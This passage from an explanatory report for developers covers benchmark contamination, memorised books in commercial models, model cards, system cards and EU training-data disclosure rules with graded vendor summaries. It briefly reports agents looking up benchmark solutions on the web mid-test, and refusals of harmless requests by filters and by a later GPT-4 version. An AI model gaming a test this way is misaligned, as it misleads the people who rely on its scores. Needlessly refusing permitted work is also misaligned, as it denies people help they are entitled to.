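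OpenAI also audited 27.6% of the tasks, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected working repairs. A model that has memorized the original repair can pass such a test, while a model that writes its own working repair may fail. A developer comparing two models by their scores could therefore choose the one that had memorized more of the benchmark.

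*BenchChecker* (2026) examined 159 entries on the leaderboards of SWE-bench Verified and a related benchmark for Java. After it removed tasks that the models had probably seen, closed models scored significantly lower on the rest. The remaining tasks may have been harder for other reasons. Where a vendor had not published a model's training cutoff, the study assumed it was three months before release.

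Later training can hide evidence that a model was trained on benchmark questions. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained models on half the questions of each benchmark and used ten detection methods to compare the two halves. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, then concealed the overlap between the training data and the benchmarks. A model can also get answers during the test. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) discusses agents that find benchmark questions and solutions on the web while they are working, which can inflate a score even if the training data contained neither.

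### Memorised books

A model that reproduces a long passage gives much stronger evidence of having been trained on it than one that only assigns it a high probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the chance of a match by luck is at most roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If each of the next 50 tokens could plausibly have been one of two, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, continuations. Even after a million attempts, the chance of a lucky match is about one in a billion. With only five tokens there are 32 continuations, so a match is almost no evidence of training.

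*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3 models had memorised some books about ten times as extensively as the researchers' worst-case estimates. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, then tested commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied a short opening passage from each of thirteen books and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words in the output. These were their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

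| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them. Most attempts with other books recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers had mainly chosen books that a Llama model was known to have memorised. As a control, they tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and recovered nothing. They used only one control book, but the models are unlikely to have reproduced passages of several thousand words by coincidence.

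A failed attempt to extract a text is much weaker evidence about the training data than a successful one. Ahmed and colleagues recovered nothing from *The Duchess War*, a novel from 2012. The vendors may have left it out, the models may have been trained on it without memorising it, or the experiment may have failed to extract the memorised text. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but the researchers do not conclude from this that it had memorised only that chapter.

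Claims about memorised books also depend on how researchers count matches. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that specially adapted commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper, one of the researchers behind the commercial book tests, argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) that this figure is invalid. It counts matches of only five words, while the usual minimum in the field is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages, and the models produced roughly 100 times as much text as each book contains, so a phrase such as "two cups on the table" may match by chance. Cooper accepts that the longest passages, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine, and disputes only how much of each book the models had memorised.

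### What a developer can infer

A developer has good reason to doubt that a model's score on a public benchmark will carry over to new inputs, especially if the benchmark is older than the model. No vendor in the 2025 transparency index adequately reported the overlap between its training data and test data, and outsiders can seldom measure it. A practical solution is to test the model on questions that have never been online, such as a sample of customers' requests. If the model does much worse on these than on the benchmark, the cause may be overlap or harder questions, but the lower score is the better guide to how the model will perform in the application.

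Gaps in the training data are harder to find than overlap. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model was trained on much Welsh law, and has 1,000 Welsh judgments to test. If the test performed as it did on OLMo 2, it would flag about 38 judgments if the vendor had trained on each of them once, and about 10 if it had trained on none. That difference is noticeable, but to attribute it to training on the Welsh judgments, the developer would need a nearly identical model trained without them, which no commercial vendor offers. Without that comparison, the developer couldn't rule out that training on English judgments had produced the same 38 flags.

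Even a perfect test would show only what share of the Welsh law judgments a developer tested was in the training data, not what share of the training data was Welsh law or whether the vendor had included anything on a subject the developer forgot to test.

Dates are uncertain for a similar reason. A vendor may have collected one website just before the stated cutoff and another three years earlier, so the training data could include this year's tax rates but only an old version of the guidance on how to apply them. A membership test is hardly worth running to check whether the data covers a group of people. The developer in Glasgow would have to collect Scottish recordings before testing whether the vendor had used them, and could more simply use those recordings to measure how many words the service gets wrong.

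### What complete training data would leave open

Full access to the data would settle some of these questions. Before their experiment, Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's training data for runs of 40 or more words that also appeared in their supposedly new documents, and removed 156 documents as a result. A vendor could search its own training data for a benchmark in the same way, although the search would miss paraphrased questions. The vendor could also measure how much of its text was in Welsh.

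Predicting the model's behaviour from the data is much harder, partly because later training weakens the effect of earlier documents. Documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted in roughly the first sixth of the training stage had kept at most 21% of their peak effect by its end. The researchers then trained the model further to turn it into an assistant. The inserted documents kept 89% of their average effect, but the documents responsible for it changed considerably. The correlation between a document's effect before and after this training was only 0.32. Someone with the complete list of documents still could not have said which ones had a lasting effect. These results concern the probability that one small model assigns to texts, so they are only indirect evidence about how well a model answers questions.

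The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered far fewer opinion questions than the March version, although the two probably shared the same pretraining. If so, a list of the pretraining data would have been the same for both, and no one could have predicted the change from it. Records of the later training might have helped, since that is when vendors usually teach a model which questions to decline. But such records would not have helped developers anticipate the problems with Claude Code in 2026, which involved no new training data.

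## Model cards, datasheets and the evidence on whether they help

In 2018, four groups of researchers proposed standard documents to accompany AI products. Datasheets and data statements describe datasets, model cards describe trained models, and FactSheets describe cloud services. The vendor or the dataset's creator writes each document, so it can help a developer only if the writer has measured something useful and is willing to publish it.

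### Four formats

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes documenting datasets as the electronics industry documents components, where even a simple component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. The proposed questions cover a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. They include whether the data is a sample of something larger, how representative it is, and whether there are tasks for which nobody should use it. Datasheets are meant for people who create datasets and people who choose them. A developer who calls a cloud service neither creates nor chooses the dataset, but could still use a datasheet to guess where the model might be weak.

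The researchers tried the questions on product teams at two large US technology companies. Teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when they were in a separate section, so the researchers spread them through the other sections. After advice from lawyers, they also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones.

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed a more specific format for language data. It covers the variety of language, the speakers, the annotators (who labelled the data), the speech situation, the type of text, the recording quality and the curators' reasons for choosing the texts. It also has room for other information and for the statements of any older datasets included. Bender and Friedman want a full version with each dataset and a summary of 60 to 100 words wherever somebody uses the dataset. They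 wrote for language technologists and policymakers, but they also want data statements in the documentation of finished systems, where a speech service's customers would see them. From an entry such as "English as spoken in Palo Alto, California", the developer in Glasgow would know what to test.

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a document of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The breakdown of test results by factor is the most important part for showing where a model fails. Factors include groups of people, equipment such as cameras, and surroundings such as poor light. The intended readers range from machine learning engineers and software developers to policymakers and people affected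 by a model's decisions. Mitchell and colleagues ask for less information about training data, and if the data is proprietary, they ask for at least the basic distribution of groups within it.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards, one of which covers Perspective, the service that scores comments for toxicity. An earlier version of Perspective performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while a later version performed more evenly. Both were tested on artificial sentences with different identity words inserted, and the card includes a warning that these cover only a small set of comments. The 2024 audit of moderation services supports that warning, because Perspective missed three-quarters of indirect hate, a weakness the artificial sentences were not designed to find.

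IBM's is the only one of the four formats written specifically for cloud services and the developers who call them. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018), in *FactSheets*, modelled it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer itself attests that a product meets a standard. Their questions cover purpose, basic performance, safety, security and lineage (the history of the data and models), though "Proprietary" is a valid answer. Vendors should state how the service performs on data unlike its training data, which datasets they trained it on, and how much each update changed its performance. Any change to the service requires a new version of the FactSheet, and the old versions stay unaltered.

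Arnold and colleagues' sample FactSheet for an imaginary fingerprint service shows how much even a conscientious vendor might leave out. It gives an equal error rate of 3.7%, the rate at the setting where false matches and false rejections are equally common. It includes a warning that the service works less well for manual labourers and children, but no measure of the difference. Without that figure, a lock manufacturer could not estimate how many warehouse workers the service would shut out. The vendor tested for fairness on its own employees and other office workers in its building, who are unlikely to include many manual labourers. Arnold and colleagues expected real vendors to give more detail.

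| Format | Subject | Main readers | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | People who create or choose datasets | Unknown training data |
| Data statement | A language dataset | Language technologists and policymakers | Unknown training data, especially whose language it contains |
| Model card | A trained model | Engineers, developers, policymakers and affected people | Unstated failure limits, and training data in part |
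| FactSheet | A cloud service | Developers who call the service | All three, if the vendor answers |

### A failure limit with numbers

The two sets of entries below are invented examples for an image-labelling service. Both could be true and would fill the relevant sections of a model card.

| Entry | Vague version | Specific version |
|---|---|---|
| Poor light | Accuracy may be lower in poor light. | With a threshold of 0.9, 40% of 2,000 labels were wrong on photographs with brightness below 20 out of 100. On brighter photographs, 7% of 2,000 were wrong. |
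| Threshold | Choose a threshold that suits your application. | Raising the threshold to 0.97 on dark photographs keeps 540 of the 1,200 correct labels and 95 of the 800 wrong ones. |
| Version | We update the model regularly. | These results apply to the model of March 2, 2026. |
| Untested conditions | Results may vary. | We have not tested fog, snow or infrared cameras. |

Suppose 30% of the labels in a developer's application come from dark photographs. The specific version lets the developer estimate the overall error rate before writing any code:

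0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 7% ≈ 17%.

If the application sends dark photographs to a person, the error rate on the remaining labels falls to 7%. Raising the threshold to 0.97 for dark photographs would cut their error rate to 95/635, or 15%, but would lose more than half of the correct labels. These estimates assume that the developer's dark photographs resemble the vendor's, so a small test is still worthwhile. The developer couldn't do any of these calculations from the vague version.

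### A fixed document for a changing service

A model card describes one version of one model. Mitchell and colleagues want a new card with each release, but a developer whose cloud service switches models without notice may have the right card for every version and still not know which version labelled a given photograph.

A service can also combine several models. *Pretrained AI Models* (2019) objects that model cards don't capture how performance changes when somebody fine-tunes a model for another task, and that fact sheets neglect new combinations of models. Arnold and colleagues do discuss services built from other companies' components, and suggest attaching each component's FactSheet. But separate test results may not predict the combined result, so the complete service has to be tested too. Suppose a service transcribes speech and then translates the transcript, and each component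 gets 90% of its test sentences right. If the translator does equally well on correct transcripts, and wrong transcripts always lead to wrong translations, the whole service gets 81% right. If the translator was tested on edited text and struggles with spoken sentences, the figure will be lower.

In 2019, Cummaudo and colleagues also thought that model cards and datasheets were aimed more at machine learning engineers than at application developers. They proposed three ways to put some of the missing information into the service itself.

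**Dated versions** would extend version pinning to image services. Each request would include the date on which the developer finished testing.

A model identifier would accompany every answer. A program could send it to a separate endpoint and receive the model's version, training date or list of possible labels. If a vendor discovered that one model had mislabelled animals, a developer who had saved the identifiers could find the affected photographs and reprocess only those. Rekognition now partly does this by returning a model version with its labels.

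Cummaudo and colleagues suggest that the service return an error message instead of labels when it cannot classify an image. The message could be "insufficient information" for a one-pixel image, "too many objects" for a crowded table, or "unknown object" for something absent from the training data.

The error message is the hardest of the three to provide. A few lines of code can reject a one-pixel image, but detecting that an object is unfamiliar requires another prediction, which can also be wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show something the model cannot classify. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly rejects 5% of the others would return 90 correct error messages and 495 mistaken ones. Cummaudo and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations may not all be feasible, and suggest that vendors at least document such limits.

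### System cards

The behaviour of a product built on a language model also depends on hidden instructions, safety filters and other software. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) note that components may behave differently within a larger system. Researchers have therefore recommended documenting the whole system as well as its parts, for instance with a diagram of how the parts interact.

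System cards, which vendors such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish with major language models, are meant to describe the system around a model as well as the model itself. A system card can report how often a model complies with harmful requests when its safeguards are active, which a card for the model alone would not show. Developers need this information because a filter can block a harmless request that the model would have answered.

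*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) reports that most system cards concentrate on the model and omit the system's other components and controls, such as access rules, data retention and rate limits. Vendors also use different sections, metrics and risk categories, which makes their cards very hard to compare. The paper proposes "living" system cards that record updates and repaired hazards across releases, like a software changelog.

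The problems with Claude Code in March and April 2026 came from changes to the software around the model, so a card written when the model came out could not have described them. A living card could have listed the new default effort and the 25-word instruction on the days Anthropic introduced them, but it could not have listed the caching bug until Anthropic had found it.

### How many models have cards, and how complete they are

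The largest studies of model cards examine those on Hugging Face, a website where companies, researchers and hobbyists share models. Most are models that users can run on their own machines, not cloud services. The studies are therefore better evidence of what people write in model cards than of what cloud vendors disclose.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site on October 1, 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, but these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

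| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Only about 7% of all models, including those without cards, had a limitations section. Only 27% of these sections discussed limits of the model itself, which is about one card in 20. Where evaluation sections gave results, these tended to be averages over a whole test set, which can hide poor performance on particular kinds of input, such as night photographs or Scottish voices. Keyword searches can miss limitations described under unusual headings, but they can also count sections with almost no content.

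Later studies suggest that cards have become more common. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), 67% of Hugging Face models had one. The median card was 238 words long, which is short for a format with nine sections.

The evidence on completeness is mixed because researchers choose and score cards differently. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that more than 90% of 100 cards included evaluation metrics and about 60% described unsuitable uses. However, it counted even superficial mentions, and its sample was far smaller than Liang and colleagues', so these percentages are poor evidence that evaluation sections became six times as common. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) assessed machine-readable inventories generated from Hugging Face pages and found that they covered, on average, only 19.5% of the expected model-card documentation.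 This could be an underestimate, because a program that fills in an inventory may miss information written as ordinary prose.

Popular models still have better cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reviewed 18 popular cards, 12 of which had explicit sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. That share may overstate how well popular models are documented, because the sampled cards had a median of about 1,040 words, more than twice the median for popular models generally.

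Disclosure seems to depend heavily on who makes the model. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored 26 cards for code-writing models on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as informed consent, fairness and accuracy. Average scores for model families ranged from 0.87 for OpenAI's gpt-oss to 2.58 for models from BigCode, an open research project, while models in the same family differed by at most 0.65. If the task itself made disclosure difficult, the families should have had more similar scores, so vendors' habits and policies are a more likely explanation. The large differences between companies in the 2025 transparency index fit this explanation.

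### What adding a card did to downloads

Liang and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments on the effect of model cards. They chose 42 popular models with no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for them, which averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each. The researchers compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards with those of 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

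The estimated effect is the change in downloads for the models that received cards minus the change for the comparison group, which removes any rise or fall that affected both groups. Downloads of the first 26 models rose by 2.2% and those of the comparison group by 2.4%, so the estimated effect is −0.2 percentage points. Downloads of the other 16 models rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while those of the comparison group did not change significantly.

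The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is unconvincing because they published the two batches only a week apart, and the holiday fell within the three weeks after both. The second batch had 16 models, so a few unusual ones could have produced much of the rise. The experiment is some evidence that cards can attract users, but the effect needs a larger test.

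Downloads are also an imperfect measure of whether a card helps. A developer who reads that a model fails on night photographs and chooses another has benefited from the card without adding to the model's downloads. A card might also raise downloads by advertising the model well, even if it doesn't help developers choose.

### Do readers understand and use them?

Interviews offer more direct evidence about readers, although the samples are small. *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people as they explored standard and interactive cards. Ten were experts in machine learning, language technology or AI ethics, and the others were analysts without that training. Only six of the ten experts were already familiar with model cards. One expert thought standard cards resembled "a summary of an academic paper", and others objected to the jargon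 or wanted advice on what to look at and why it mattered.

The interactive version let readers enter their own sentences, upload data and examine results for particular groups. Crisan and colleagues concluded that careful design and interactivity help non-experts, but one expert warned that the interactive features were hard to find. The researchers did not test whether readers chose better models or built more reliable applications afterwards.

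Developers seem to want this kind of information. For *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (2019), IBM interviewed six data scientists, who said they could use FactSheets to compare models or understand ones they had inherited from colleagues. One was already writing long reports to justify choosing one model over another. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports that people looking for models on Hugging Face often abandon a model if its documentation leaves them uncertain, and check what they read against other sources. Abandoning a model is easier for these users, who have many alternatives, than for a developer whose application already depends on one vendor's labels.

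Writing documentation can also affect the people who write it. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) studied data scientists using a tool that prompted them as they documented their work, and found that they considered the model's context and ethical issues more deliberately. The result may not apply to an employee who fills in a blank template, without prompts, just before a release.

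More information can also mislead. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes an online experiment in which participants judged whether eight candidates would pass the bar exam, with help from a biased model. The researchers varied how much detailed but distracting or incomplete information accompanied the model's predictions. As the title indicates, this information led to unjustified support for the model. The experiment concerned explanations of predictions, not model cards, but a long card that omits the important error rate could plausibly have the same effect.

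Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and found that only eight came with evidence from use in practice. They found 14 further papers with relevant evidence, but much of this research concerns how organisations produce documents. None of the studies described here measured whether developers who read a card built applications that failed less often.

### Cost, honesty and box-ticking

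Winecoff and Bogen list insufficient incentives and resources among the main obstacles to documentation. Writing a card can be quick, since the Hugging Face employee needed only 40 minutes, but obtaining new results takes longer. Checking the 4,000 labels behind the specific entry on poor light would take about 11 hours at ten seconds each, plus the time to collect the photographs. A large vendor has the resources for this, but the work must be repeated for each new condition and each new model. Missing records are a harder problem, because once the work is finished it may be very difficult to reconstruct how a team made its decisions.

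A bigger objection is that vendors report on themselves. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card is only as accurate as its creator is honest, and thought it unlikely that standardisation would soon prevent misleading results. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found a significant gap between the performance that model providers claimed and what others measured. The gap need not involve dishonesty, because a provider may have tested the model on easier material than its users give it.

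Vendors can also complete every section without telling the reader much, which is why Gebru and colleagues worded their questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. A disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not for production use, doesn't tell a developer which inputs to check. Yet among the 100 most downloaded models that Liang and colleagues examined, 89% of limitations sections contained a disclaimer, while 54% discussed a limit of the model itself.

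Automation could reduce the work of documentation, but the inventors of these formats disagree about whether to use it. Arnold and colleagues hoped that software would eventually complete nearly all of a FactSheet while a team built and ran the service. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they wanted people to reflect as they answered the questions, and perhaps change how they collected data. Both positions are reasonable, because software can record an error rate, but the team still has to consider whether it should have collected the data.

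Automation works best when the software measures what it reports. About 85% of the environmental sections Liang and colleagues found came from model-building tools that wrote part of the card automatically. A vendor could similarly run its image tests before each release and add the results to the card. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) explores having a language model write the card, and *MetaGAI* (2026) provides a benchmark for such systems. A language model can organise scattered records, but it cannot supply an error rate that nobody measured, and it might invent one.

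Automated quality scores carry a similar risk. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) proposes giving contributors scores based on a card's table of contents and word statistics, and updating templates to match the cards of popular models. The scores could reveal missing sections with little effort. But a writer could raise the score by adding headings and text, and popular models would be a poor guide if most left out numerical failure limits.

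Arnold and colleagues argue that vendors who report their own test results should not choose the metrics and test conditions, because they might pick ones that flatter the service. If every image service reported errors on the same kinds of dark photographs at specified thresholds, a developer could compare the services directly. Arnold and colleagues think that sufficiently precise rules could make compulsory outside testing unnecessary, except perhaps for the most consequential uses.

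Even with such rules, voluntary outside checks would be useful, and outsiders can check failure limits more easily than training data. But if the test photographs are public, they could end up in a vendor's training data. Keeping them secret does not fully solve this, because the tester has to send them to the vendor's servers to run the test. The tester would need new photographs for each round, or an agreement that the vendor will not train on them.

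## Disclosure laws and what companies have published under them

Model cards and datasheets are voluntary, so a vendor can publish a vague one or none. The EU and California require some disclosure, but their laws deal mainly with training data and much less with failure limits. They probably don't cover ordinary image-labelling services.

### What the EU requires

Article 53 of the EU AI Act gives vendors of general-purpose AI models two duties that could help developers. Under Article 53(1)(b), a vendor must give companies that plan to build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. According to Recital 101, these companies need that understanding to build the model into their products and meet their own legal obligations. Under Article 53(1)(d), the vendor must also publish a summary of the content it used for training.

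The EU AI Act's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that vendors must give developers. This includes the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system that can use it, the rules of acceptable use, the release date, how the model works with other software, and the type and origin of the training data. Much of this already appears in ordinary documentation.

The list does not include test results. Vendors must record their evaluation results in separate technical documentation, which they have to provide only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request. If a vendor had measured how often its model misreads insurance contracts, a regulator could ask for the figure. The developer of an insurance application would have to rely on the vendor's general duty to explain the model's limits, which a vendor might try to meet with a sentence such as "the model can make mistakes with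 legal documents".

The duty also lets vendors protect trade secrets and send the information to developers without publishing it, so outsiders can't easily check whether vendors comply. Under AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, vendors that sign this part of the EU's voluntary code commit to keeping the documentation up to date and giving developers the information they need. Vendors of open-source models may be exempt from the duty to inform developers, but they still have to publish the summary.

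### Services that fall outside

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter per token of training text. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to

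6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²²,

or three-quarters of the threshold.

The threshold is only a guide. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that a smaller model can qualify and a larger one may not, depending on whether it shows "significant generality", which the guidelines do not define. Models built for one specific task, such as modelling the weather, are unlikely to qualify.

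An ordinary image-labelling API almost certainly falls outside Article 53 too, because it chooses words from a fixed list and so neither generates language in the usual sense nor performs a wide range of tasks. A model trained only to transcribe speech does produce text, but it is probably not general enough to qualify, so the developer in Glasgow can't expect help from Article 53 either. If a vendor rebuilt its labelling service on a large model that also answers questions and writes text, that model could be covered. The customer might then be able to read a summary of the model's training data, but not find out how often it mislabels night photographs.

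Other rules can apply to image services when companies use them for purposes the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and the sorting of job applications among these purposes. Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to come with instructions that state their expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it, which is the closest the Act comes to requiring disclosure of failure limits.

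Developers will have to wait for those instructions. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses like these, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Even then, the duty may fall on the developer who sells the finished recruitment tool. That developer would need the vendor's figures or would have to measure accuracy independently.

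### The template for training summaries

Vendors must write their public summaries using the six-page template that the European Commission released in July 2025. The table shows what each part covers and how a developer might use it.

| Part of the template | What vendors must state | Possible use to a developer |
|---|---|---|
| General information | The vendor and model; the kinds of training data (text, image, audio, video or other); a size band for each | Shows whether the model was trained on audio or images at all |
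| Public datasets | The public collections used | Helps the developer avoid testing the model on data it has already seen |
| Private datasets | Whether the vendor licensed data or got it from other companies | Little |
| Crawled data | The names of the crawlers and the largest domains | Could show whether the vendor collected a particular court's website |
| User data | Whether the vendor trained on data from its products' users | Warns a developer to check the terms before sending confidential text |
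| Synthetic and other data | Whether other models produced training data, and which | Hints at errors that two models may share |
| Data processing | How the vendor respects opt-outs and removes illegal content | Little |

Vendors report the size of their text training data by choosing one of three bands: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The largest dataset in the middle band can be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. Maynard found that the top band already included Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5 and SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters. A vendor that trained on 12 trillion tokens would choose the same band as one that trained on 50 trillion. Open Future, which had proposed its own version of the template, criticised the Commission for accepting broad ranges instead of precise figures.

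The questions about sources have a similar weakness, because vendors have to say whether they used a type of source but not how much of their data came from it. A vendor that licensed 90% of its text and one that licensed a single small dataset would both answer yes. The question of whether the vendor trained on users' data is more informative. Maynard found that OpenAI and Meta answered yes, while the open European projects answered no.

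The rule on domains is also unclear. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, August 2025) reported that vendors did not know whether to list the top 10% of domains for each kind of data or for all data together, or how to measure the size of a site's content. Suppose a vendor scraped text from 1 million domains and video from another 100,000. Separate lists would name 100,000 text sites and 10,000 video sites. A combined list would also name 110,000 sites, but if the vendor ranked them by file size, as many as 100,000 could be video sites. The Commission would need to settle these questions before anyone could compare two vendors' lists, if vendors began to publish them.

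Vendors can give more helpful detail in an optional comments field. The summary for Bielik, a Polish language model, says that its training data focuses on Polish and EU law and administration, and includes Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. A developer building a service for Polish town halls would learn more from this sentence than from any of the size bands.

### How AIAL grades the summaries

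*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes how the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin grades the summaries. Evaluators check each summary against 242 items, such as whether it gives a contact address or names a dataset. Each item is scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score is multiplied by a weight that reflects the item's importance.

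Each item falls under one of six quality measures. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency grade, while accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness grade. The evaluators average the scores within each of eight sections of the summary and then across the sections, so the 14-item section on user data counts as much as the 46-item section on crawled data.

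One person scored the first five summaries and another verified the results, and they recorded no disagreements. But the second person had already seen the first one's answers, so this agreement is less reassuring than two independent scores would be. The paper's overall scores also differ from the averages of its section scores. For example, the eight transparency scores for an image model from Bria AI average 92.5%, but the paper gives 87.0%. Small differences between grades are therefore not worth much attention.

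The method also favours vendors with simple data. A vendor that used no customer data can say so in one word and get full marks for that section. Bria trains only on licensed images, which the template requires little information about, and it scored 100% for transparency in six of the eight sections. Its customers can be fairly sure the images were legally sourced, but they might still not know whether the images include many of, say, Scottish towns.

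"Usefulness" is also defined narrowly here, as how easily people can find, understand and act on a summary, especially to enforce their rights. A high grade doesn't mean the summary would help a developer predict when the model fails.

### What vendors had published by December 2026

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four summaries, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, all of which have since published summaries. AIAL's list grew from 39 summaries on August 7 to 80 by early December, and AIAL had graded 64 of those 80.

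Vendors published more summaries between August and December but did not catch up. Summaries existed for 39 of 59 listed models in August (66%) and for 80 of 126 in December (63%), while the number of models that AIAL believes still need one rose from 20 to 46. This comparison is rough, since one summary can cover several models. Twelve of the 16 summaries awaiting a grade were Microsoft's, and some of these describe models from 2023, such as Phi-1, for which the deadline is August 2027.

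AIAL's grades for usefulness show the same gap between small open projects and the largest vendors as its grades for transparency.

| Vendor and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| OpenLLM France, Luciole Base | A | A+ |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Amazon, Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
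| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

Simple data explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because Phi-4, a fairly small model with public weights, has the worst grades on the list. Where Microsoft should have stated whether it used a type of data, it wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft can write better summaries, since those for its newer MAI models mostly earned a C+ and a C.

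AIAL found other omissions besides unnamed websites and undated web archives. Some vendors, including Mistral, did not give the names of their crawlers, which website owners need in order to block them. Others were vague about what they had done. For example, Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, so readers cannot tell whether it did so for that model. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material from the training data.

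It was often unclear which models a summary covered. Google used one document for a whole family of models even when it had trained them differently, while Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate ones that often showed important differences. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none that AIAL could find for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is a modified version of Luna, one summary may be enough, unless the changes were substantial.

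The count of 46 missing summaries depends on such judgements. Fourteen of the models are Google's and six are Anthropic's, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google might argue that its family documents already cover some of its models. On the other hand, the list includes nothing from Alibaba or Moonshot, whose models AIAL discussed in August, when it could find only one summary from a Chinese vendor. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have since published summaries.

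The summaries can be hard to find, which limits their use to developers. The EU has no central register of them. AIAL discovered some almost by accident, and OpenAI keeps its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its documentation for each model. Maynard found summaries as PDFs, web pages and, in one case, inside the source code of an interactive page.

### Fines, questions and complaints

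Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes, and in serious cases have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a vendor up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million.

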